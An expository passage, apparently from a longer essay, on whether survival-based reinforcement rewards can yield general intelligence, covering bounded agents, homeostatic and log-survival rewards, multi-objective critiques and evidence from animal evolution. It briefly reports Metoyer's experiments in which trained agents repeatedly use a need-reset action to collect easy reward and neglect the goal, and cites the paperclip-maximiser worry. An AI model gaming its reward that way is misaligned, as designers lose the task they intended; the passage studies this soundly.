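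With more procedures to choose from, an agent can do better by running a quick one first and then slower ones, keeping the best answer so far. In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network when about six letters arrived per minute, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable. Russell and Subramanian conclude that an agent facing unexpected demands should have a range of default behaviours, from simple to sophisticated.

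The proofs also show that a machine can learn to perform nearly as well as the best sequence if its learning method reliably finds a nearly optimal procedure for each running time. But they don't apply directly to survival, because each letter is a separate problem and a mistake with one doesn't affect the next, whereas a forager that makes the wrong choice may die.

### Intelligence measures that charge for time

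Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence ignores thinking time. Two agents that would choose the same actions get the same score, even if one would need so much computation that it never acted. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* considers two ways to correct this. One is to adjust an agent's reward for the time it uses, but an agent that acts randomly and very fast could then turn a tiny reward into a high score. The other, which the paper adopts, is to give every agent the same time budget and, preferably, to let the game continue while the agent thinks. The agent practises for as long as it chooses within the budget, then switches permanently to a phase in which its rewards count, so a forager could die many times while practising without penalty.

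Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is immortal and runs on a computer outside its world. Orseau and Ring first put the agent's program and memory inside the environment, which can then change or destroy them. They then have the environment run the program too, so that the agent has only as much computing power as its surroundings provide. The value of such an agent is

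$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[ \gamma_t \, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t}) \right]$$

where $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent at time $t$, $\pi_{<t}$ is its history before then, and $\rho$ (rho) is the probability that the environment turns that history into that state. The function $u$ assigns a value to the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount. The formula contains no separate actions or observations, because everything the agent does or perceives is a change in the world that contains it. The best agent is the starting program, up to some maximum length, that has the highest expected value.

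One of Orseau and Ring's examples, set in the Game of Life, has a pure survival reward. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their eight neighbours. The agent is a patch of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the heart is intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Orseau and Ring suggest that an agent with a large enough starting patch may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently, but they don't show that it would. Some small stationary patterns absorb a glider that hits them at the right angle, so if gliders came from only a few directions, armour made of these patterns might protect the heart as well as intelligence could.

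Orseau and Ring also note that no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all worlds of this kind, since a world that contains the agent's program could give that program no reward and all the others full reward. Which agent is best therefore depends on $\rho$, the behaviour of the actual world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that their framework includes no method for working out $\rho$. The framework defines the best limited agent exactly but leaves open whether that agent would be generally intelligent.

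### Three limits on human minds

Griffiths makes a more concrete proposal about which limits produce which abilities. He argues that much of what is distinctive about human intelligence comes from three limits:

| Limit | Why it matters | Abilities it is said to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A lifetime offers less than a million hours of experience | Learning from few examples |
| Computation | Each person has one brain of fixed capacity | Dividing problems into parts and reusing partial solutions |
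| Communication | Nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another | Language, teaching and knowledge that builds up over generations |

The need to survive further limits the time available for learning. Someone who had to see thousands of tigers before they could recognise one would be killed first. A short life also discourages exploration, much as a low discount factor does.

But a limit can make an ability valuable without providing a way to acquire it. To learn from a few examples, a person needs an inductive bias, meaning any influence on a learner's conclusions other than the data. A forager with a short life and no useful bias would die before it had learned much. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied much of this bias in humans, in a process comparable to pretraining a machine on a large dataset.

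Griffiths mainly wants to explain why machines may develop a different kind of intelligence from humans. His examples from 2020 include the language model GPT-3, whose training text would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud, and AlphaGo, which learned Go from several human lifetimes of simulated play. Experts sometimes found AlphaGo-like systems alien because they could not identify the subgoals behind the moves. Griffiths explains that a system with enough computing power can plan to the end of a game and doesn't need subgoals.

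He also observes that being eaten by a tiger may not be a bad outcome for a system that can pass its experience on to another copy. Similarly, a forager that learns over many simulated lives accumulates experience even though each life may be short, so it is under much less pressure to learn quickly than an animal is.

### The big world hypothesis

The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh. They treat this as a permanent condition. In a talk summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed explained that such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. He argued that learning methods that work well for networks with spare capacity can fail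 for such an agent, and that methods that need little computation and never stop learning are more promising.

In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says the world is obviously far more complex than any one mind, because it contains many other minds. An agent can therefore have only rough approximations of it, and he thinks the agent should keep adjusting them to suit the part of the world it is in, without trying to cover the rest.

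This advice differs from the argument for general rules. A forager that followed it would learn about the plants on the north shore while it lived there and could forget them when it moved south. Its knowledge would be local, and only its ability to learn would be general. This ability could be very broad, since it would have to work in every region the forager might enter, but the size of the world alone doesn't show that it would extend to new goals.

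A small agent also has to decide what to learn. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the problem of choosing which information to take in, keep and discard. *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents with little memory, including some based on neural networks, can come close to the best possible performance if they allocate that memory well. The Edinburgh slides also present a 2022 theorem by Dong and colleagues, in which a limited learner falls short of the best unlimited agent by an amount that depends only on the learner's size and the environment's complexity. That shortfall could still be large in a very complex world.

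Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, turned the hypothesis into a formal model. Like Orseau and Ring, they make the agent part of a larger computation, so that the world always has more capacity than the agent however large the agent becomes. Their agent has no survival reward. It tries to maximise a quantity called interactivity:

$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

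$K$ is the same measure of complexity that Legg and Hutter use, and "future" and "past" refer to the agent's observations and actions. The second term is the complexity of the future for someone who already knows the past. Interactivity is therefore high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits how much interactivity it can achieve, and that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could at maximising a practical version of interactivity.

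The result about learning follows largely from the practical measure of interactivity, which compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a copy that has stopped. If the first predictor also stops, the two make the same errors and the score is zero. Survival rewards don't automatically fall to zero when learning stops. On a small island that never changed, a forager that had learned enough could stop learning and live just as long.

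Their experiment is more informative about whether agents can keep learning when they need to. Each agent received only its own actions as input and had to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable. Agents with a standard kind of deep neural network could not sustain this. Agents with deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps between layers, succeeded by producing a gradually changing wave of actions. Adding layers improved their scores a lot, and widening the layers improved them slightly. So an agent can fail to learn continually even when its task requires it. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could learn any behaviour that requires no more interactivity than it has, including behaviour that maximises rewards. That would connect continual learning to general ability, but they did not test it.

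### When it pays to adapt

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has to be finite, so it must manage its memory and computing power. It has to work in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value with delay. It also has to be open, accepting tasks whatever their content, even if they conflict with its beliefs or exceed its skills.

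Wang's requirement of openness demands more than limited resources alone, because without it a system with little memory could avoid difficulty by accepting only the tasks it can already do. He also rejects Russell and Subramanian's approach of choosing the best program from a given set, because he thinks an intelligent system has to assemble its solutions as it goes, under time pressure that it can't predict. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he argues that systems with limited resources differ fundamentally from those with unlimited resources, and need not become more like them as their resources grow.

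By "adapt", Wang means making a reasonable attempt based on past experience, whether or not it succeeds. *On the universal definition of intelligence* lists his definition among those closest to being generally accepted. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, argues for giving somewhat more weight to success at tasks, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. A survival reward depends only on success, so a forager that revises its beliefs sensibly and then starves gets less reward than one that follows a fixed routine and lives. Such a reward can therefore favour intelligence in Wang's sense only where adapting helps the agent stay alive.

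Wang says intelligence has the advantage where the world changes, but slowly enough for past experience to remain useful. In a fairly static world, he expects fixed instincts to do better because they are simpler and more efficient. In a completely unpredictable world, he says, neither instinct nor intelligence works.

The forager's plants illustrate why. Suppose the forager knows which three features matter, one taste safely reveals whether a combination is edible, and the eight answers may be reassigned at random. If the answers never change, a forager born knowing them makes no mistakes, while a learner makes about four before it has tried all eight combinations. If they change every 10,000 plants, a learner that notices each change makes about four mistakes each time, but a forager with fixed answers is soon right only half the time. If they change every ten plants, the learner is right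 about 70 per cent of the time, and if they change with every plant, it can only guess.

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) describe a control system they designed around Wang's definition. They state that it needs an environment whose regularities last long enough for it to observe them. Their prototype started with a small amount of built-in code and learned to take part in real-time dialogue by watching people. They still let it use purpose-built components for tasks such as speech recognition, arguing that specialised solutions are always more efficient when the task and its environment are well defined.

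A limited agent therefore benefits most from general rules when many situations share a pattern, the pattern lasts long enough to learn, and the agent has time to use it. A reflex is better if danger comes too quickly for that, and memorised answers may be enough if the same few situations keep recurring. Most worlds contain a mix of these conditions, so the agent that lives longest is likely to combine general rules, reflexes and memorised answers. A harsher world could make it rely more on its reflexes.

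## How survival is written as a reward, and what such a reward leaves out

To train an agent to stay alive, a designer has to express survival as a numerical reward, and the choice of numbers changes which behaviour the agent learns. Under some choices, an agent that lives longer does not earn a higher return.

### One point per step alive

The simplest version is the forager's reward of 1 for every step on which it is alive. Suppose the forager runs the same risk of dying, $h$, at every step. The probability that it is still alive after $t$ steps is $(1-h)^t$, so its expected return is

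$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-h)^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

Without discounting, this would equal $1/h$, the number of steps the forager can expect to live. Discounting shrinks the differences between long lives:

| Risk of death per step | Expected life in steps | Expected return, γ = 0.99 | Expected return, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 66.9 | 166.8 |
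| 0.25% | 400 | 80.2 | 285.9 |
| 0 | unlimited | 100 | 1,000 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, halving the forager's risk of dying at each step from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent doubles its expected life but raises its return by only a third. Halving the risk again raises the return by only a fifth.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses an identity that explains the pattern. If an alarm rings with probability 1 − γ at each step, the return multiplied by 1 − γ is the probability that the agent is still alive when the alarm rings, regardless of what happens afterwards. With γ at 0.99, the alarm rings after about 100 steps on average, and a forager with a 1 per cent risk of dying at each step has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving until it rings.

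Discounting does no harm as long as the risk stays constant, because the safer policy has the higher return whatever γ is. It can favour a policy with a shorter expected life when the forager must accept more danger now to be safer later. Suppose the forager can stay where it is, at a risk of 1 per cent per step, or cross to a safer shore. The crossing takes 50 steps at a risk of 2 per cent each, and the risk after that is only 0.2 per cent per step. A forager that crosses can expect to live about 214 steps, compared with 100 for one that stays. But with γ at 0.99 the expected return is 44.6 for crossing and 50.3 for staying, so a perfect learner stays and, on average, dies sooner. Raising γ to 0.999 makes it cross, but for any γ below one there is some temporary risk that would lengthen the forager's expected life and lower its return.

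### The probability of surviving every step

Yoshida starts from a different aim, which is to maximise the probability of surviving all of a given number of steps. That probability is a product with one factor for each step, whereas reinforcement learning adds rewards up. Logarithms turn products into sums, so Yoshida sets the reward to

$$r_t = \log P(\text{alive at } t+1 \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the agent and its world. A step that the agent is certain to survive gives 0, a step with a 1 per cent risk gives about −0.01, and a step with an even chance of death gives −0.69. Certain death would give minus infinity, so Yoshida assumes that every state leaves some chance of survival.

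In Yoshida's small grid, the reward (leaving poison aside) is −(E − 60)²/1000, where E is the battery level. The reward is 0 at a level of 60 and −0.4 at 40, which corresponds to a 67 per cent chance of surviving the step. The agent can therefore learn from a falling battery long before it dies.

This only works if the risk of death is available to compute the reward. Yoshida assumes that the agent or its body has this information, and suggests that evolution might provide it. If the island had a berry whose poison the forager's body could not detect, the reward would not fall when the forager ate it.

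The sum of logarithms is also only a lower bound on the quantity that Yoshida wants to maximise, and the two can rank risky plans differently. Suppose mild and harsh winters are equally likely. One plan gives the forager a 40 per cent chance of surviving either kind, and another gives it 90 per cent in a mild winter and 1 per cent in a harsh one. The second plan gives the better overall chance, 45.5 per cent, but an agent trained on the logarithms would choose the first, because its average logarithm is −0.92 and the second plan's is −2.36. Yoshida adds that an agent may learn faster from a different reward, since rewards with the same best policy can lead to different learning speeds.

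### Keeping the body near its set points

Homeostatic rewards replace the risk of death with something that a body can measure. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give each internal variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, an ideal value called its set point. They call the overall distance from the set points the drive, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

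$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^{*}-h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m} \qquad\qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Here $H_t$ is the list of all $N$ internal variables at time $t$, $h_{i,t}$ is one of them and $h_i^{*}$ is its set point. The exponents $n$ and $m$ control the shape of the function, and Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$ to match how animals behave.

To see what the formula does, give the forager a set point of 60 for energy, add a need for water, and let $n$ be 4 and $m$ be 2. The same meal of five units then has very different values:

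| Energy before the meal | Shortage of water | Reward for the meal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 275 |
| 50 | 0 | 75 |
| 60 | 0 | −25 |
| 30 | 40 | 118 |

Food is worth more when the forager is hungry and less when its thirst is more urgent, and it has negative value when the forager is already full. The forager also avoids risk. At an energy of 30, it prefers a guaranteed meal of five units, worth 275, to an even chance of ten units or none, worth 250 on average.

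Adding up the discounted rewards over a long life gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive, $D(H_0)$, so the policy with the highest return is the one that minimizes the discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this equivalence and show that it depends on discounting. With γ equal to one, a forager that nearly starves, sinking from an energy of 60 to 10, and then recovers to 60 loses 2,500 points of reward and gains them back. Its total reward is the same as that of a forager that never left 60. A homeostatic reward therefore needs γ below one, whereas a reward of one point per step measures the length of life best when γ is as close to one as possible.

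In the grid, Yoshida's agent loses an amount proportional to its squared distance from 60 at every step, while Keramati and Gutkin's agent gains whenever that distance shrinks. The equation also shows that both rewards favour the policy with the smallest discounted sum of squared distances. In general, though, a homeostatic reward promotes survival only to the extent that distance from the set points reflects the risk of death. A review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, cites an argument that the properties of the drive fit ecological curves of survival probability.

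An agent that learns from this reward can act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and a cue came before each injection. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, whereas a controller that corrected deviations only after they occurred would not.

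An animal can't wait for digestion to find out how much a meal helped its body, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates the reward from taste and smell. The estimate can be wrong. They model very tasty food by adding a bonus $T$ to the reward for eating it. With a squared drive, the agent settles above its set point by $T/2K$, where $K$ is the food's real contribution to the body. A bonus of 50 on the forager's five-unit meal would make it keep its energy near 65 instead of 60, so it would overeat even though it was maximising its reward correctly.

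The theory is also incomplete in ways that matter for general intelligence. Keramati and Gutkin say that it does not cover rewards without a bodily set point, such as novelty or company, and that animals sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic, citing evidence that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates hunger, and a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points. But if a designer can add a set point for anything, the theory explains each new behaviour by giving it its own need, whereas Silver and colleagues' argument requires such behaviours to arise from a need as basic as hunger.

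How much an agent must do to earn a homeostatic reward also depends on how quickly its body uses up its resources. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that in the original theory the internal state stays fixed while the agent does nothing, so the agent could reach its set point once and never act again. They let the internal state drift continuously, so that the agent has to keep finding what it needs.

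### Learning from a rare and late signal

A reward of one point per step is frequent, but it is the same at every step until the agent dies, so only deaths distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Suppose the forager tries two policies for one life each, with a 1 per cent and a 0.5 per cent risk of dying at each step. The more dangerous policy will produce the longer life about a third of the time. If the risks are 1 per cent and 0.9 per cent, it will do so about 47 per cent of the time, so an agent that improves in small steps needs a great many lives to tell which changes helped. A death also doesn't show which earlier action caused it. A value function can spread the information back to earlier steps, but the agent has to learn that function from the same deaths.

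One remedy is for the designer to replace the reward that defines the task with a different one that lets the agent learn the task. This approach builds on Singh, Lewis and Barto's separation of evaluation from learning, and *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) is part of this work. According to *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), an agent with limited powers of reasoning does worse at its task if it tries to optimise the reward that defines the task.

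The forager that does not cross to the safer shore shows how this can work. With γ at 0.99, its return for crossing is 5.7 lower than its return for staying. A single internal reward of 30 for arriving would be worth about 6.6 at the start, after discounting and the risk of dying on the way. The forager would then cross, so adding a reward for something other than survival would raise its expected life from 100 steps to 214.

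But whoever set the bonus had to know, or find out by trial, that the far shore was safer. According to Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues treats internal rewards as the result of an evolutionary search over possible reward functions. If a limited agent needs such a search, its abilities come only partly from its own pursuit of survival.

In the main task of Metoyer's own experiments, an agent on a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a reward only for reaching the goal, 11 of 20 training runs succeeded. All 20 succeeded when Metoyer gave the agent three artificial needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, and a homeostatic reward for relieving them. The improvement seems to have come from rewarding the agent once for each useful step, because needs that built up again afterwards did not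 speed up learning. The reward helped because Metoyer had designed it to include picking up the key and opening the door, which the task required.

Metoyer next added an action that reset all three needs at once. Across four training settings, 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

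The agents would have earned more reward by reaching the goal. Homeostatic rewards cannot add up to more than the starting drive, so an agent that ignored the goal could earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7. They acted almost at random, but they chose the reset action often enough to keep their needs low. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset restored success in all 20 runs of one setting. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that frequent rewards for relief kept the agents from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments used two small grids and one learning algorithm, and the agents could not die, but the results still show that a limit on the total reward does not guarantee that a learner will find the best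 policy.

### Survival alone in a muscle-driven body

If extra rewards can help an agent survive, rewarding only survival might not make it survive better. Milosevic and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid with 22 muscles. They measured survival as a calculated probability of continuing, which falls whenever the body walks too slowly or too fast, hits the ground too hard, strains its joints or uses too many muscles at once.

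Two agents, trained in three runs each, differed only in their reward. One received 1 minus its muscular effort at each step, and the other received 1 regardless of effort. Both rewards were weighted by the probability that the agent had survived so far.

| Result at the end of training | Reward for survival and low effort | Reward for survival alone |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of survival | 0.691 | 0.683 |
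| Task reward | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Average violation of limits per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| Episode length (maximum 1,000 steps) | 922 | 935 |

The differences in survival and episode length are within the variation between runs. The agent trained on survival alone used more effort and violated the limits more. (Average violations can rise without reducing the probability of survival if they are concentrated in a few steps or come late in an episode.)

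The first agent also had a survival reward, since the 1 in "1 minus effort" rewards it for every step it survives, so the comparison is more even than it sounds. Even so, the best possible policy for survival alone must survive at least as well as any other policy. If the second agent did no better, either there was little left to gain or it didn't find the better policy. Milosevic and colleagues present the test as a diagnostic for one body and do not claim that either agent survived as well as possible. Another of their results suggests that additional signals can help learning. When they removed every limit except the minimum speed, the agents ended up using more effort, even though the reward was still higher for low effort.

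Milosevic and colleagues wrote a range of walking speeds into the definition of survival, so the agents did not discover walking as a way to survive. The researchers searched extensively for limits that produced a humanlike gait, and they note that without such limits, the policy requiring the least effort would be not to walk.

### One number or several

A body has several needs, and a single reward has to represent all of them with one number. Silver and colleagues wrote that such a reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues argue that combining objectives this way loses something, because weighted sums restrict which solutions an agent can find.

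Suppose the forager can settle in one of three places. The first supplies 10 units of food and no water, the second 10 units of water and no food, and the third 4 units of each. The weighted sum of food and water is highest at one of the first two places whatever weights the designer chooses, but the forager would die at either. With equal weights of 0.5, the three places score 5, 5 and 4.

This objection holds for weighted sums but not for every single-number reward. A reward of one point per step alive favours the third place, because the forager can live only there. Keramati and Gutkin's drive also favours the third place. With set points of 10 units of each and the same exponents as before, the drive is 100 in the first two places and about 51 in the third. A survival reward combines needs according to how they affect survival, which no fixed set of weights can do.

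Vamplew and colleagues' argument about flexibility is harder to answer. A single reward fixes how much each objective counts, so an agent trained on it learns only one way of trading them off. An agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can follow its current priorities while also learning policies for others, which it can use if its priorities change. This flexibility is central to Silver and colleagues' own definition of general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a method for several rewards can handle a single reward as a special case, but not the reverse.

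Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with one reward might develop separate internal goals on its own, but they think it more practical to build them in. They take support from animals, which appear to have several objectives and even several learning systems. Simulations provide some support too. Yoshida and colleagues report that Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner, let the learners compete to choose the agent's actions, and found this more efficient in complex environments. Efficiency is a good reason to build agents this way, but it doesn't show that an agent with one reward could never become as flexible.

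Vamplew and colleagues are also concerned about safety. They compare Silver and colleagues' pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal without limit, with disastrous results. They argue that even if one reward were enough to produce general intelligence, it would not make that intelligence safe. They suggest that an AI should learn good policies for many priorities, and that an overseer should review the results and adjust which policy the AI follows. A homeostatic reward at least sets a point at which the agent has had enough, though Metoyer's agents show that this does not make an agent's behaviour predictable.

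### Goals that no fixed reward can express

David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that there are goals no reward of the usual kind can express, because such a reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the forager uses two paths and should either keep left on both or keep right on both. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then going left must be a best choice on the first path, and going right must be a best choice on the second. A forager that keeps left on the first path and right on the second therefore earns just as much, although it breaks the rule. A reward that depends on the whole history could prevent this, because it could take into account which side the forager had used before. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) defines rewards in this broader way and relies on Bowling and colleagues' arguments for its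 assumption that a single number captures the agent's goal.

Bowling and colleagues place conditions on preferences, including the standard axioms of expected utility and a further axiom about time. One of the standard axioms is that an agent that prefers plan A to plan B should still prefer A when the same chance of some third plan is mixed into both.

Goals that set a minimum level of safety break this rule. Suppose the forager should collect as many stones as it can while keeping at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving the winter. Plan A gives it a 96 per cent chance and one stone, and plan B gives it 94 per cent and ten stones, so it should choose A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether it follows its chosen plan or stays in a perfectly safe cave with no stones. Its chance of survival becomes 98 per cent with A and 97 per cent with B. Both are above 95 per cent, so it should switch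 to B, which offers more stones.

This problem arises when an agent has to stay reasonably safe while doing something else. It doesn't arise when the agent only maximises its expected lifespan, because that goal involves no threshold. To combine safety with a task, Milosevic and colleagues add a constant survival bonus to the task reward. With any fixed bonus, the sum is an ordinary reward, but the bonus needed to reach a given level of safety depends on how dangerous the world is. If the designer demands a particular level, the training procedure therefore has to measure how often the agent survives and keep adjusting the bonus.

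## Evidence from evolution and animal learning

Life on Earth is the only known case of general intelligence appearing after a long period of pressure to survive and reproduce. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* treats this as proof of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, though it doubts that anyone has the resources to repeat the process. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument for AI in general, that animals show intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people built aircraft.

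The argument for learning from survival rewards holds only if survival pressure produces general intelligence fairly reliably, and not just once by luck. An agent trained on a reward would also have to learn in something like the way that worked in nature.

### Similar abilities in distant relatives

Luck is a less likely explanation if complex cognition arose several times. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, and *Time in mind*, a 2026 review of research on memory and the sense of time, describe several lineages in which it did:

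| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | Some of their abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Using tools, judging numbers, recognising themselves in mirrors |
| Crows and their relatives (corvids) | 300 to 320 million years ago | Making tools, planning ahead, deceiving rivals that might steal food |
| Octopuses and cuttlefish (cephalopods) | More than 550 million years ago | Using tools, communicating visually, remembering past episodes |

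The common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, so neither humans nor octopuses can have inherited these abilities from it. Their brains also differ in structure. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, which mammals rely on to remember events, yet they pass tests of a similar kind of memory. In one test, a cuttlefish learns that the same cue leads to different outcomes in different settings. After a delay, it has to choose between cues that look identical, so it can succeed only by recalling where and under what conditions it learned about each.

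Corvids and parrots match primates on many tasks, according to *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*. Researchers often suggest that a complicated social life drove the evolution of intelligence, but *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* points out that cephalopods learn and remember well although they are relatively unsocial. More than one way of life therefore seems able to favour flexible behaviour.

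It is less clear that these animals have general intelligence. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (2017) notes that researchers had mostly tested each corvid species on its speciality, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and food storage in scrub jays. Nobody had a test of general ability that worked across species, as an IQ test does across humans. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) criticises the common assumption that distantly related lineages evolved the same general capacity to different degrees. Shulman and Bostrom add that an animal can behave cleverly through mechanisms that evolution could not have extended to a human level, just as programmers could not turn a chess program into a generally intelligent one.

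*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021) describes humanlike intelligence as having arisen late and only once, even though apes, elephants, whales and some birds share many of its components. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to become a dominant tool-user may prevent others from doing the same. If so, the absence of other such species is only weak evidence of how hard it was to evolve humanlike intelligence from the abilities these animals share.

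### When a large brain is worth its cost

Most animals survive with very small brains. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of about 10¹⁹ living insects, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ people. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and a fruit fly about 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If survival pressure were enough to produce large brains, such brains should be far more common.

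Large brains need a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Intelligent animals also tend to mature slowly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour, especially where animals die young and have little time to use what they learn.

A larger brain can be a disadvantage to the forager if its life is short. Suppose the forager gathers exactly as much energy as it uses. A larger brain raises its energy use by 10 per cent from birth and, after 100 steps of learning, lets it gather 30 per cent more. The extra energy gathered makes up for the extra energy used only at step 150, so a forager that usually dies by step 120 is better off without the larger brain. The writer Gwern argues that curiosity, too, is useful only in a long enough life, and only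 in the moderately unpredictable surroundings where Wang expects intelligence to have the advantage.

People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone practised science, so natural selection cannot have favoured those brains because they were good at it. Science is the best natural example of transfer, since abilities that evolved for other purposes turned out to work on problems such as the structure of atoms. But this happened in one species, and only after many generations had accumulated knowledge, so it shows that survival pressure can lead to very general abilities, not that it usually does.

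### What our own existence can tell us

Shulman and Bostrom explain that intelligence could be very hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve comes from a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them.

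Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Under the self-indication assumption, people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers like them exist. This multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to outweigh trillion-trillion-to-one evidence for hard evolution. However, under the same assumption, people must also become certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them if they initially gave that any nonzero probability, which many find hard to accept.

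Under the self-sampling assumption without that extra rule, people should instead reason as if they were random members of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. They can then infer almost nothing from their existence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved.

Traits outside our own ancestry can still be evidence of how readily evolution produces them. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which humans could have evolved without. If it were equally likely beforehand that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers, finding it on Earth would make the second possibility 100 times more likely than the first. The same reasoning applies to crows and octopuses, since humans could have evolved without them too.

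The separate evolution of intelligence therefore counts against the idea that the step from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain requires extraordinary luck. But it can't rule out luck in the features that the lineages share, and they share many. Eyes evolved separately in many groups, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. Similarly, some equally old feature of nerve cells could have made later intelligence possible.

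### Clues from timing

The dates of evolutionary events offer another way round the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that human evolution depended on a few "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. Suppose there are $n$ such steps, which have to happen in order, and the planet is habitable for a time $T$. Among the rare planets where all of them happen, the share that finish by time $t$ and the average finishing time are

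$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n}{n+1}\,T$$

*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the second expression. Humans appeared when Earth was about 4.5 billion years old. If Earth stays habitable for six billion years in total, that is three-quarters of the way through, which is when the last of three hard steps would occur on average.

The first expression limits how many hard steps there could have been. If Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left and there were seven hard steps, only about a fifth of successful planets would have finished them as early as Earth did. With 100 steps, fewer than one in a billion would have, so a long series of lucky accidents is a poor explanation of human intelligence.

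But the dates don't show how unlikely each step was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson in which someone has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. In those successes, a lock that would normally take a million years takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours, because slower attempts ran out of time. Even a single hard step could therefore make intelligence extremely rare.

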